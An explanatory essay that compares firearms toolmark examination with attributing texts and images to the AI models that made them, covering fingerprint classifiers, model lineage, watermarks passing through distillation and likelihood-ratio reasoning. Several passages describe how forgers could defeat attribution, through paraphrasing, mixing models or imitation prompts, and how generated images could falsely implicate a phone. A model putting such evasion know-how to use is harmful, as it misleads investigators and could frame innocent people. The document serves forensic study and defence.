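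Computing power is a smaller obstacle than the paper suggests. The paper optimistically estimates that the Frontier supercomputer could compare a text of 100,000 tokens with every catalogued model in about 1.3 seconds. Checking everything that Americans generate in a year would take about 200 years, but a newspaper with one forged letter only has to check that letter. The newspaper would also need the models' weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their main models.

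Even a short list of sources takes work to maintain, because a classifier can lose its ability to recognise earlier sources as it learns a new one. *When New Generators Arrive* (2026) tests classifiers that start with three to five sources from a set of human writers and five language models, then learn the rest one at a time.

The best evidence on unlisted models comes from Copyleaks, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three different classifiers to recognise text from the Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI families, and accepted an attribution only if all three agreed. The classifiers disagreed on 1.06% of 200,000 texts from those families. When they agreed, they were wrong on about one text in 850.

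The researchers then tried four models from outside the list:

| Unlisted model | No agreement | Attributed to a listed family |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 100% | None |
| Phi-4 | 99.3% | Less than 1% |
| Mixtral | 65% | 26% to OpenAI, 8.8% to Llama |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.7% | 74.2% to OpenAI |

The rule almost never failed on listed families, but it gave a wrong answer for nearly three-quarters of DeepSeek-R1's texts. One model can resemble another for several reasons, including training on its output, but the investigator would see only that three classifiers agreed. Sun and colleagues got a similar result when they left Grok-2 out of training, with their classifier attributing 82.8% of Grok-2's responses to ChatGPT. A high closed-set score is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will perform when the true source is missing from the list.

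### How a text differs from a bullet

Anyone can change the words in a letter, whereas a criminal can damage a bullet but can't easily give it the striae of another gun. If the forger in the invented example replaces two of the three uses of "such as" with sentences that contain "according to", model A's score falls from 6 to 2, model B's rises from 2 to 6, and the program picks the wrong model. A classifier with thousands of features would be harder to fool, but the forger can have another model rewrite the letter.

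Modarres and colleagues used a language model for all their paraphrases, and warn that their changes don't cover everything a human editor might do. Correcting a few commas would probably leave the model's habits intact, while replacing every sentence could remove nearly all of them. The letter might also have several authors, whereas a bullet normally passes through only one barrel. A forger could write the opening, take the middle from one chatbot and the ending from another. A program that gives the whole letter a single score would not show that its parts came from different sources.

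A user can also tell the model how to write. Bitton and colleagues, citing earlier research, state that fingerprints persist when prompts ask for different styles. The tests with shorter answers and plain text support this only for mild instructions. A forger could paste in ten letters by a real politician and ask for an imitation, or supply samples of a rival chatbot's prose. Investigators who suspect this should give similar instructions to every candidate model and check whether the classifier can still tell them apart.

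People who read chatbots' answers every day may also start to write like them, using "certainly" and "overall" more often without noticing. If many people do, these phrases become weaker evidence that a model wrote the letter. A classifier that has only models on its list will also attribute a human letter to one of them. The references should therefore include letters that people are known to have written without AI, preferably from the same period as the forgery.

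Text is better evidence than a bullet in one respect, because a letter keeps the same words however many times people forward it, whereas a bullet that hits a wall may lose the marks an examiner needs. But formatting can disappear when someone retypes the letter or pastes it into an e-mail, so investigators should ask the newspaper for the file as it first arrived.

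## Checking for marks that related models share

A forged letter may resemble one chatbot's writing because that chatbot produced it, or because a related model with the same writing patterns did. Firearms examiners have the same difficulty with subclass characteristics, so they consider how the manufacturer shaped the metal before they rely on a mark.

### How gunmaking repeats a pattern

When a tool cuts brittle metal, the chips break off in small, irregular pieces and leave a rough surface that the next part is unlikely to share. If the metal is ductile and the edge is sharp, the chip comes away as one continuous ribbon, and the edge cuts its outline along the whole surface. It can then leave nearly the same lines on the next part. A new, undamaged edge can do this as easily as a nicked one.

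AFTE and NIST's *Subclass Evaluation* (2026), a flow chart of how examiners currently work, lists the marks that common methods leave:

| Marks on the metal | Usual cause | Subclass marks |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines | Broaching, sometimes milling | Possible |
| Circles | Milling or turning | Possible |
| Arcs | Milling | Possible |
| Crosshatching or irregular straight lines | Grinding or filing | Unlikely |
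| Grainy surface | Blasting with beads or grit | Unlikely |
| Smooth surface | Tumbling or another fine finish | Unlikely |

A broach is a long tool with many teeth that shapes metal in one pass. Milling uses a rotating cutter, and turning shapes a part on a lathe. Manufacturers also mould small parts, such as firing pins, from metal powder. One mould can produce about 250,000 parts, so a flaw in the mould could appear on many guns.

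How well marks in a barrel transfer to a bullet also depends on their direction relative to its path. A bullet travels along the rifling, so lines cut in that direction can transfer intact. A drill leaves rings around the bore, and because the bullet moves across them, any pattern in their spacing does not transfer.

Ruger barrels are a counterexample to examiners' earlier belief that land impressions were free of subclass marks. The manufacturer had used a broach to bring the bores to size before rifling them, and consecutively made barrels left strikingly similar lines on the land impressions. The lines were slightly further from the edge of the land in some barrels than in others. An examiner with bullets from the whole run could use this shift to find the right barrel, but an examiner with one damaged bullet and one suspect gun could easily dismiss it as damage and make a false identification.

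Barrels made one after another don't always share such marks. *Evaluation of Subclass Carryover and Suitability of Individual Characteristics* describes ten consecutively made Glock barrels that showed no sign of them in casts of the bores or on the fired bullets. In *A Preliminary Study of the Manufacturing of Breech Faces*, Franklin and Morris (2024) compared manufacturing methods more systematically by broaching, milling and turning consecutive breech faces, the surfaces that support the base of a cartridge. They knew of no earlier fundamental study of this kind, so general lists like the one above probably draw heavily on case reports and studies of particular guns.

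### How an examiner checks a mark

If the laboratory has the gun, the examiner can make casts of both ends of the barrel and compare the casts. A line that runs the whole length may continue into the next barrel. A line that starts or stops partway shows that something changed during the cut, such as a chip breaking off, so the next barrel is unlikely to have the same line in the same place. The examiner then compares the casts with test-fired bullets, finds the striae that the continuous lines made, and disregards those striae when deciding on an identification.

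Without the gun, the examiner must infer the manufacturing method from the bullet alone, which is much harder. In the procedure that AFTE and NIST describe, the examiner selects an area of the bullet, considers whether subclass marks could appear there, and examines it under higher magnification for breaks and wear. Marks that other guns might share can still help line up two bullets, but they can't support an identification. If the bullet has no other usable marks, the examiner records that limitation.

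An investigator can collect output from models related to a commercial image generator and check whether it has the same statistical pattern. This is the nearest equivalent to examining a cast of a tool, because the generator can't be cast and the pattern has no visible start or end.

### A fingerprint from a set of images

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published LineagePrint, a method that compares sets of images with a register of known generators. It is designed to identify the generator or family of generators that made a set, or to detect that the source is not on the register. It does not need any generator's weights.

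LineagePrint first passes each image through a network that other researchers had trained to distinguish real photographs from generated ones. This gives 384 numbers per image. Many of them reflect the subject or the processing, so the method looks for combinations of numbers, called directions, that separate the generators. It uses linear discriminant analysis, which favours directions with a high value of this ratio:

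λ = variance between the generators' averages / variance among images from the same generator

Suppose one direction mostly reflects brightness. Two generators differ by 2 units on average in this direction, but images from each generator typically vary by 20. In another direction, the generators differ by only 1 unit on average, but images from each vary by 0.5. The second direction is much more useful for telling the generators apart, even though their averages are closer.

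The method then projects every image onto the chosen directions, which means that it keeps only the image's position along them, and averages the positions. For a set S of k images, the fingerprint is:

f(S) = (1/k) × Σ Wᵀφ(x) − m

Here φ(x) is the list of 384 numbers for image x, and W contains the chosen directions. m is the average position of other generated images given the same processing, and subtracting it removes shifts from processing such as JPEG compression. In the invented example, averaging 16 independent images would reduce the typical variation from 0.5 to 0.125.

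Chen and colleagues tested whether LineagePrint could tell that 29 models were missing from a register of 12 generators. They used sets of eight images and ten kinds of processing, and reported the AUC, which here is the chance that a random set from an unregistered model looks less familiar than a random set from a registered one. LineagePrint scored 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the best competing method, which used the same averaging and correction for processing.

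LineagePrint's score fell to 0.63 when it had one image instead of eight. It would help little with a single photograph of a flooded station, but it could help if one account had posted eight fakes. The investigator would need good reason to think that one generator had made them all, because the method gave many more false alarms when two of the eight images came from another generator.

### Which descendants keep the family's fingerprint

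For the main test of ancestry, Chen and colleagues used 18 models with known relationships. The models came from the SD1, SD2 and SDXL families of Stable Diffusion, plus Playground v2. Five were merges, which developers make by averaging the weights of two models. The researchers derived the directions from 2,189 other generators, registered one base model for each family, and then compared sets of 16 images with those bases.

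LineagePrint attributed the eight light descendants to the right base in 551 of 576 image sets, or 96%. This group included a lightly fine-tuned model, a distilled model (one trained to imitate another) and four merges. It matched the five heavy style fine-tunes, which developers had retrained for a distinct look such as anime, to their base in only 1 of 360 sets. Each model supplied 72 sets from only 400 prompts, so the sets reused images. The totals therefore overstate the evidence, which comes from eight light descendants and five heavy ones.

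Two newer families, FLUX.1 and SD3.5, showed a similar but less tidy pattern. The table gives some of these results and two from SDXL, all from a test with 17 registered bases.

| Model | Relation to the family's base | Sets attributed to that base |
|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper-XL | Light fine-tune of SDXL | 100% |
| Animagine-XL-3.1 | Heavy fine-tune of SDXL | 0% |
| FLUX.1-lite-8B | Distilled from FLUX.1-dev | 96% |
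| FLUX.1-Krea-dev | Variant of FLUX.1-dev | 0% |
| Merge of FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-Krea-dev | Half-descended from the base | 99% |
| SD3.5-large-TurboX | Faster version of SD3.5-large | 99% |
| SD3.5-large-turbo | Distilled from SD3.5-large | 1% |

An investigator can't tell from a label such as "distilled" whether a model has kept the fingerprint, so the only safe course is to test the model itself. In the table, one distilled model nearly always matched its base and another almost never did.

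For lightly fine-tuned models, the family's fingerprint is a subclass characteristic, so a set of images that matches SDXL could come from SDXL, DreamShaper-XL or another close relative. Each model may also have individual characteristics, but a program needs reference images from that model to find them. When Livne and colleagues left fine-tuned models off their program's list of possible sources, the program often confidently attributed those models' images to a listed relative.

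In the heavily fine-tuned models, the inherited mark has faded or changed so much that an investigator who finds no match with SDXL cannot rule out a model made from SDXL. Animagine's images, for example, were closer to another base model than to SDXL, so a program that had to choose a source from the register would have chosen the wrong one.

A model made by merging two others can have marks from both parents. Gun barrels have no equivalent, because manufacturers can't average two barrels. When the researchers mixed Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its descendant DreamShaper-8, the mixtures with 25%, 50% and 75% of DreamShaper-8's weights had fingerprints 14%, 29% and 47% of the way from Stable Diffusion 1.5's to DreamShaper-8's. All three were closer to Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose autoencoder they had kept.

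The researchers also measured how well distance from a base reveals family membership. They compared sets from 25 relatives with every registered base and got an AUROC of 0.92, which means that a set and its own family's base will be closer together than a set and an unrelated base about 92% of the time. That is good enough for a lead, but the closest base can still be the wrong one. In a larger test with 495 fine-tuned models that users had published, the method chose correctly between two broad families 87% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

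### Marks that come from one component

Chen and colleagues found that the fingerprint of Playground v2, which shares SDXL's architecture and autoencoder but was trained separately, was 6.85 units from the SDXL family. Members of the same family were 3.30 units apart on average. The fingerprint they measured is therefore not a class characteristic of the architecture.

A different program can give more weight to a shared component. When Livne and colleagues grouped generators by the features their program had learned, HiDream, which uses FLUX's autoencoder, fell among the FLUX models. Their program examines images at full resolution, whereas LineagePrint shrinks every image to 256 by 256 pixels, which probably removes some of the decoder's fine texture. The same image may therefore contain several marks, each shared by a different group of models, and an investigator needs to know which ones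 a program detects.

The decoder leaves the mark that distinguishes SD1 from SD2. The decoder swap already described changed the attribution of all 24 sets from version 1.5 to version 2.1. When Chen and colleagues made the reverse swap, only one of 24 sets kept its original attribution. Openjourney was made from version 1.5 but comes with a different decoder. When the researchers gave it the decoder from version 1.5, LineagePrint traced all 24 sets to version 1.5.

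The mark that separates these two families therefore comes from the decoder, which is a removable part. The mark may be an individual characteristic of the decoder, but it is a subclass characteristic of the models that use that decoder. An investigator who finds it should name the decoder and then look for other evidence about the rest of the generator.

Image size can also change the attribution. When the researchers generated images at 512 pixels with SDXL, DreamShaper-XL and Playground v2, none of the sets kept its original attribution. In a separate test, they also registered FLUX.1-dev and SD3.5-large at the smaller sizes, and 182 of 192 sets from four related models then matched the right family. Reference images should therefore be generated at the same size as the questioned images were. Resizing them afterwards is not equivalent, because the generator leaves its marks when it creates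 the image.

Artistic style can also be misleading. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on photographs and on anime. In the features that LineagePrint uses, the base model accounted for 61% of the variation and the style for 24%. In features from CLIP, the general-purpose network for pictures and captions, the base model accounted for 24% and the style for 57%. A program based on CLIP could therefore group two anime models from different families. Anyone can train a generator on anime, so the style is closer to a class characteristic than an individual one.

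### AI images that match the wrong phone

Marks can also lead investigators to a different kind of source. In *Boon or Bane*, Klier and Baier (2026) tested whether the standard method for linking a photograph to a camera would wrongly link AI images to phones. The method compares a picture's noise with the phone's sensor pattern, or fingerprint. The score measures how far the best alignment of the two stands out from other alignments, and examiners conventionally treat a score above 60 as a match.

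The researchers compared images from ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4 with the fingerprints of 22 smartphones. No image should have matched a phone, but all 51 test images from ChatGPT matched every phone, a false positive rate of 100%. For the 99 test images from Firefly, the rate was 61%.

The cause seems to lie in one corner of the images. When Klier and Baier compared AI images with fingerprints of the generators that made them, the best alignment always depended on the last pixel at the tip of one corner. In one example, the correlation there was about ten million times as strong as in the surrounding area. When the image and fingerprint differ in size, the method tries many alignments and keeps the highest score, so a few extreme pixels can probably produce a match by themselves.

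The researchers then cropped every image to the central 512 by 512 pixels. The false matches with phones disappeared, while genuine matches between an AI image and its generator still scored far above 60. This is strong evidence that the anomaly in the corner caused the false matches, although the researchers don't know what produces it. They tested only two generators and rather old phones, so other combinations could behave differently.

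The anomaly can't be an individual characteristic of a phone, because it also appears in images that no phone took. The researchers warn that someone could generate an illegal picture to incriminate another person, and the standard test could then wrongly attribute it to that person's phone. Firearms examiners have some protection against such errors because they look for agreement around the whole bullet. Image examiners need a similar check, such as repeating the comparison on several separate parts of the picture.

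The threshold of 60 is also unreliable in the other direction, because some genuine smartphone photographs matched the fingerprints of the AI generators. The generators' own images matched reliably only when they were generated at the same size as the reference images. At other sizes, Firefly's images had a median score of 32, slightly below the median of 34 for smartphone photographs.

### Style that passes from one language model to another

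Developers often train language models on text written by other models. In distillation, they train a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. The student can acquire the teacher's habits without inheriting any of its weights, so two models with no common base model can have the same mark.

Sun and colleagues tested how much training on the same machine-written text reduces the differences between two models. Before this training, their classifier told the two models apart 96.5% of the time. After both had trained on the same text, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. For models trained on different machine-written text, accuracy was 98.9%. The shared text made the two models more alike, much as using one cutting tool on two gun barrels can leave similar marks in both.

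Models from the same developer can also be hard to separate. When Sun and colleagues compared four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, their classifier identified the right one 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For four models from different families, it was right 96.3% of the time. An investigator could be fairly confident that a letter came from a Qwen model but much less sure which one.

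Some habits are easy to see. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B used numbered "Step" headings in all 200 answers examined, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers. A student model trained on such answers could copy either habit. But a developer can suppress these habits with a customised prompt when collecting the teacher's answers, so a student that lacks them may still have learned from that teacher.

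Bitton and colleagues' classifiers, which were trained without any DeepSeek texts, attributed most of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI. Distillation may explain this, although the researchers did not establish the cause. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on texts from both ChatGPT and DeepSeek-V3, which is related to R1, it told the two apart 97.2% of the time. This difference is a good reason to add a suspected imitator's texts to the reference samples before naming a source.

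Even a watermark can pass from a teacher model to a student model trained on its output. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark that makes a model favour certain tokens. The researchers had a watermarked model continue 40,000 passages and trained another model on the results. In tests with two different teachers, the detector flagged 79.2% and 81.1% of the students' texts. It flagged only 1.4% and 1.3% of texts from students of unmarked teachers.

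This can help a developer prove that someone copied its model's output. But for an investigator with a forged letter, a detected watermark is ambiguous, because either the marked model or a student model trained on its output may have written the letter. The secret key makes an accidental match unlikely, but a student can still learn the pattern.

### Whether chatbots are starting to write alike

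If all language models were becoming more similar, even unrelated ones would be hard to tell apart. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides some evidence for this concern. The study gave more than 70 models a set of open-ended questions and collected 50 answers per question from each model. Models from different families often gave similar answers, sometimes with the same phrases.

The study measured similarity with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers that mainly represents its meaning. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, argue that this hides differences in wording and layout. They gave 18 models 279 open-ended prompts and compared the answers in 25 ways. For each, they calculated:

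N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

D_within is the average difference between two answers from the same model to the same prompt. D_between is the difference between answers from two models to the same prompt, and D_random is the difference between randomly paired answers. N is 1 when two models' answers differ no more than one model's own answers do, and 0 when they differ as much as random pairs.

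| What the researchers compared | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning | 0.905 |
| Information in individual sentences | 0.805 |
| Mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech | 0.715 |
| Shared words and phrases | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.242 |
| Type of opening | 0.115 |
| Type of closing | 0.101 |

Two chatbots may therefore make much the same points about a subject but word them differently. The points in a letter are mostly class evidence, since many models would make them, so the wording is more useful for attribution. The low figure for closings also fits an earlier finding by Modarres and colleagues that the end of a text was the most useful part for identifying its model.

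Models also became more consistent and, by most measures in one study, easier to tell apart between 2024 and 2026, even though the overall meaning of their answers converged. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from five model families over that period. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, and answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21.

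These differences may be smaller in a forged letter. The researchers removed instructions about style and format from their prompts, so each model could follow its own habits, but a letter to a newspaper has a conventional opening and closing.

### Which relatives to compare

Before naming a model, investigators should ask whether any of its relatives could have left the same marks. They should include these among the reference samples where they can get them:

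- the base model, and both parents if the suspect is a merge
- other descendants of that base, particularly light fine-tunes and faster versions
- other sizes and dated versions of the suspect
- for images, generators with the same decoder or autoencoder, and the suspect with any replacement decoder that its users commonly install
- for text, the models whose output helped to train the suspect, and other models trained on the same output
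- a few unrelated models, to show which marks are common everywhere

If a questioned image might be a real photograph, the comparison should also include cameras. Model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, are a good place to look for related models. But they can be incomplete, and a developer who trained on a rival's output without permission is unlikely to mention it.

Investigators should test related models with the same prompts and processing as the suspected model. If the related models match the questioned item equally well, investigators should identify the features responsible, exclude them and compare the rest. For a letter, this might mean removing a stock opening that several models use. For a picture, it might mean cropping out a corner or choosing a method that depends less on the decoder. Any features that still distinguish the suspected model from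 related ones can support a narrower attribution.

Sometimes no mark distinguishes the related models from one another. Investigators should then report the smallest group that the evidence supports, such as "SDXL or a closely related model", and should not name the member with the highest score. They should also list the relatives they tested and any known ones they could not obtain. If they have tested only the suspected model, they can report that the item resembles its output, but they have no basis for saying that the item resembles the output of related models less.

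## Turning a comparison into identification, elimination or no conclusion

A comparison shows how closely two items resemble each other, and someone has to decide how much resemblance is enough for an identification. Firearms examiners decide by eye, under AFTE's rule of "sufficient agreement". They could instead calculate a score and convert it into a conclusion by a rule fixed before anyone examines the evidence. Researchers have worked on such rules for firearms since the 1950s, and investigators of AI outputs would face many of the same problems.

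### Counting matching lines

The oldest rule counts runs of consecutive matching striae. These are neighbouring lines on one bullet that continue into lines on another when an examiner lines the two up, with no unmatched line in between. In 1959, Al Biasotti published counts of these runs for bullets from different guns. According to the Global Forensic and Justice Center's *Consecutive Matching Striae*, no run in 720 comparisons was longer than four lines. AFTE's annotated list of research, *Testability of the Scientific Principle*, gives the maximum as three lines for lead bullets and four for jacketed ones.

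In 1997, Biasotti and John Murdock proposed a rule with a safety margin. For marks with depth, an identification requires either one run of six consecutive matching lines or two separate runs of at least three in the same relative position. A questioned bullet and a test fire that share a run of four lines and, further along, a run of three meet the rule. A single run of five does not, although it is longer than any run Biasotti found between different guns.

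The rule replaces each examiner's memory of the best known non-match with a published number, but the examiner still has to decide what counts as a line and whether two lines match. In a 2023 response to a Maryland court ruling, AFTE pointed out that counting depends on the same pattern matching as the traditional method. It cited two studies that found no difference in the number of false identifications between examiners who used counting and those who did not.

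The count may also depend on the equipment. AFTE's list includes a 1998 study in which Miller and McLean compared bullets from different revolvers. On a computer monitor, they found no run longer than six lines, though six would have been enough for an identification. Under a comparison microscope, with other test fires, they found none longer than four.

Bunch (2000), in *Consecutive Matching Striation Criteria*, criticised the method on probabilistic grounds. The rule gives the same answer for a pair of bullets that barely meets it as for a pair with thirty matching lines, so it doesn't measure how much stronger the second match is.

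### Scoring cartridge cases in cells

NIST's congruent matching cells method uses a computer to match cartridge cases by the impressions that the breech face leaves on them. Parts of an impression are often poor because the metal did not press firmly against the breech face, so a single score for the whole surface would mix good areas with bad ones. The method divides the surface into small squares, or cells, and scores each one separately.

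Tong, Song and Chu (2015), in *An Improved Algorithm of Congruent Matching Cells (CMC) Method*, describe the original procedure:

1. Divide the image of one cartridge case into a grid, such as seven cells by seven, and discard cells with little or no data.
2. Move each remaining cell across the other image, at many angles of rotation, until it finds the place where it fits best.
3. Record how good the fit is, how far the cell had to turn, and how far it had to move horizontally and vertically.
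4. Count the cells that fit well enough and that also agree with one another on the turn and the two movements.
5. Declare a match if the count is six or more.

The fourth step contributes most to distinguishing one gun from two. If one gun marked both cartridge cases, every well-marked cell should need about the same rotation and shift to line up, like the pieces of a torn photograph laid over an intact copy. If two guns marked them, some cells will still find a good fit by chance, but in scattered places and at different angles. In the test with ordinary microscope images, a cell had to reach a correlation of 25%, and its rotation and position had to agree within 3 degrees and 25 pixels.

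The threshold of six was inspired by the rule for counting striae. That is a weak justification, because six cells on a cartridge case have little to do with six lines on a bullet. The threshold did work on the first test set of 40 cartridge cases, fired with ten consecutively made pistol slides. The program correctly classified all 780 pairs, of which 63 were matching and 717 non-matching. But with ordinary images, the lowest-scoring matching pair had exactly six congruent cells, so a threshold of seven would have missed it.

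Tong and colleagues then improved the way the program finds the angle of rotation. The lowest score for a matching pair rose from 6 to 11, and the count for one pair of cartridge cases rose from 12 cells to 21. A threshold therefore applies only to one version of a scoring program, and anyone who updates the program has to check the threshold again.

In a later test, the gap between matching and non-matching pairs was much wider. NIST's *How Good a Match Is It* describes 135 cartridge cases from 21 pistols, most of them consecutively made. Every matching pair had at least 18 congruent cells, while nearly all non-matching pairs had none and a handful had one or two. Any threshold from 3 to 18 would have classified every pair correctly. NIST acknowledged that the study had too few test fires to give realistic error rates for casework.

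*Topography measurements and applications in ballistics and tool mark identifications* describes a system by Riva and Champod that scores three-dimensional scans of breech face and firing pin impressions. They scanned 60 cartridge cases from one pistol, 60 from a second and one from each of 79 others, then compared the scores of matching and non-matching pairs. This gave thousands of pairs, but all the matching ones came from two guns, and guns differ in how well they mark. In a 2010 study on AFTE's list, the company Intelligent Automation found that its program's success with bullets depended on the individual barrel as well as the brand. A threshold that suits one barrel may be too strict or too lenient for another.

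### Whether laboratories use scores in casework

Scores seem to have had little influence on the conclusions examiners reported in 2025 and 2026. OSAC's *Standard Test Method for the Examination and Comparison of Toolmarks* (2025), a proposed US standard, defines a conclusion as an opinion the examiner states after interpreting the data. Its comparison procedure has no scoring step. Examiners may compare three-dimensional scans on a screen instead of using a microscope, but they still judge the agreement by eye. The 2026 flow chart by AFTE and NIST also leaves the choice and assessment of marks to the examiner.

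Some examiners count striae to supplement pattern matching. Computers also search databases for cartridge cases that might be related. These searches can give police a lead before an examiner makes the comparison that supports a conclusion.

A shortage of data is the main obstacle to wider use. In May 2025, the International Association for Identification, a professional body, argued that a similarity score alone is not enough to judge the strength of evidence. It called for databases with tens of thousands of comparisons, and for thorough validation of any statistical model before laboratories use it in casework. NIST was building such databases, but another of the association's fact sheets from that month, *NIST Forensic Programs Terminated* (2025), lists the agency's firearms and toolmarks laboratory as terminated.

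### What a likelihood ratio measures

A score of 18 cells, or 18 of anything, means little until someone knows how often matching and non-matching pairs reach it. The likelihood ratio combines these two frequencies:

LR = probability of the finding if the sources are the same / probability of the finding if they differ

A ratio of 100 means that the finding is 100 times more probable if the sources are the same. It does not mean that there is a 99% chance that they are. That chance also depends on the other evidence and on how many other sources are possible. The calculation uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

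odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × LR

Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, give the example of a ratio of 10,000. If a database search covers 100,000 equally likely guns, the odds for any one gun start at about 1 to 100,000. The comparison raises them to about 1 to 10, so the gun is probably still the wrong one. If only four guns are possible, the odds start at 1 to 3 and rise to about 3,300 to 1. (The paper gives 2,500, because it multiplies by the probability of one in four instead of the odds.)

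The researchers also estimated the likelihood ratios that correspond to examiners' conclusions. They used an earlier study in which 173 examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases of known origin. They assumed that each examiner places a comparison on a scale of support, which four thresholds divide into the five conclusions. Their model uses the spread of answers to estimate how strongly a pair of bullets supports a common source, and the known origins of the pairs to convert that estimate into a likelihood ratio.

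| Pair of bullets from the same gun | Identifications | Other conclusions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–6 | 30 | 22 | 5.4 |
| 1–1 | 39 | 13 | 22 |
| G–G | 36 | 2 | 5,106 |
| T–T | 26 | 0 | 117,563 |

Thirty examiners gave pair 6–6 the same verdict that all 26 gave pair T–T, yet the estimated strength of the evidence differs by a factor of more than 20,000. The highest estimates depend heavily on the model's assumption that opinions follow a bell curve, because a study of this size is too small to observe a ratio of 100,000 directly. The low estimates are more secure, because when barely more than half of the examiners make an identification, one examiner's identification can't be strong evidence.

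Researchers can calculate the ratio from automated scores, without asking examiners for an opinion. *Reporting likelihood ratio for casework in firearm evidence identification* (Song and Song, 2023) uses the distributions of scores for known matching and non-matching pairs. *Estimating Likelihood Ratio (LR) for Firearm Evidence Identifications in Forensic Science* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does this for congruent matching cells. Even under its least favourable assumptions, the evidence supported every exclusion by a factor of more than 100. Many laboratories nevertheless forbid eliminations based on individual marks, because the barrel may have changed since the crime. A ratio allows for such changes only if the test material includes them.

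### A rule with two thresholds

The cells method has one threshold, so it has to call every pair a match or a non-match. A rule with two thresholds leaves room for "no conclusion". Suppose investigators have a program that scores, from 0 to 100, how closely a letter resembles the output of a suspected chatbot. Before using it on the forged letter, they test it on many letters of known origin. They decide that a score of 70 or more will count as an identification and a score below 30 as an elimination. In this invented example, the tests give these results:

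| Score | Conclusion | Same-source comparisons | Different-source comparisons | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | Identification | 80% | 0.5% | 160 |
| 30 to 69 | No conclusion | 19% | 29.5% | 0.64 |
| Below 30 | Elimination | 1% | 70% | 1/70 |

Each ratio is the third column divided by the fourth. An identification is 160 times as likely when the suspected chatbot wrote the letter as when another source did. An elimination is 70 times as likely when another source wrote it as when the chatbot did.

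"No conclusion" also carries some evidence. Its ratio would be exactly 1 only if same-source and different-source comparisons were equally likely to fall in the middle zone. Here the ratio is 0.64, which counts slightly against the suspected chatbot. One such result hardly matters, but several can. If an account posted eight letters and each independently scored between 30 and 69, the combined ratio would be 0.64 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 1/34. Real letters from one account are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure would probably be closer to 1. (How studies should count inconclusive answers when they calculate error rates is a separate question.)

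The zones also discard information. A letter that scores 71 gets the same ratio as one that scores 99, although the second is probably much stronger evidence. Investigators could instead calculate a ratio for each exact score, but they would need far more test letters, especially for scores that different sources rarely reach.

The right thresholds depend on which mistakes matter most. A newspaper looking for leads might accept one false identification in every fifty different-source comparisons, but a court would want far fewer. Aggadi and colleagues point out that a categorical conclusion is a decision, and a sensible decision takes into account the consequences of each kind of error. Examiners rarely know enough about a case to weigh those consequences. A fixed rule at least makes the trade-off visible, which here means accepting 0.5% false identifications and 1% false eliminations.

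### The number of candidates

The same identification can be strong or weak evidence of the source, depending on the number of candidates. The next table gives the probability that the suspected chatbot wrote the letter, using the ratios from the example and assuming that all candidates were equally likely before the comparison.

| Candidates | Before the comparison | After an identification | After "no conclusion" | After an elimination |
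|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99.4% | 39% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 5% | 89% | 3.3% | 0.08% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 45% | 0.3% | 0.007% |

With 20 candidates, the odds that the suspected chatbot is the source start at 1 to 19. Multiplying by 160 gives about 8.4 to 1, or 89%. With 200 candidates, the odds start at 1 to 199 and rise to only 0.8 to 1, or 45%. The result under the rule is still "identification", although the suspected chatbot is more likely than not to not be the source.

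If investigators run the comparison on all 200 candidates, the true source has an 80% chance of reaching the upper zone. Each of the other 199 has a 0.5% chance, so on average about one of them will reach it. Someone who searches a list this long and stops at the first high score is therefore about as likely to have found a false match as the true one.

A stricter threshold would make identifications more reliable. Suppose that raising it from 70 to 80 left 60% of same-source comparisons and 0.1% of different-source ones in the upper zone. The ratio would be 600, and an identification among 200 candidates would have about a 75% chance of being correct. However, fewer true sources would be identified. If the lower threshold stayed the same, the share of same-source comparisons ending in "no conclusion" would rise from 19% to 39%.

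Candidates are rarely equally likely. If half of all letters written with AI in that country came from the suspected chatbot, it would be a likely source even before the comparison. Aggadi and colleagues argue that examiners should not estimate these starting odds, because doing so could expose them to details of the case that bias them. A likelihood ratio lets examiners describe their own comparison and leave the starting odds and the final conclusion to the jury.

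### Siblings in the upper zone

The 0.5% figure is an average for different sources, and it applies only if the alternatives resemble the ones in the test. Suppose the test letters came mostly from unrelated chatbots, but the suspected chatbot has a sibling fine-tuned from the same base model, and the sibling's letters reach the upper zone 20% of the time. An identification is then 160 times as probable for a letter from the suspected chatbot as for one from an unrelated source (80/0.5), but only 4 times as probable as for one from the sibling (80/20).

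A few siblings can change the result considerably. Take the list of 20 candidates again, but let three of the other 19 be siblings of this kind. After an identification, the probability for the suspected chatbot is:

80 / (80 + 3 × 20 + 16 × 0.5) = 80/148 = 54%

Without the siblings, it was 89%. The letter, the score and the rule are all unchanged.

Investigators should therefore calculate at least two ratios, one against unrelated sources and one against the closest known relatives. The second is necessary because a program can assign high confidence to the wrong relative, as Livne and colleagues found with fine-tuned image generators. OSAC bars firearms examiners from basing an identification on possible subclass marks, whereas a ratio of 4 lets investigators report weak evidence without presenting it as an identification.

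### A threshold that limits false eliminations

In the invented example, the investigators chose thresholds of 30 and 70 and then measured the results. They could instead choose the error rate they are willing to accept and use reference samples to set the threshold. Chen and colleagues do this in LineagePrint, which compares sets of images with a register of known generators. They use split-conformal calibration, a general statistical technique that doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution of scores.

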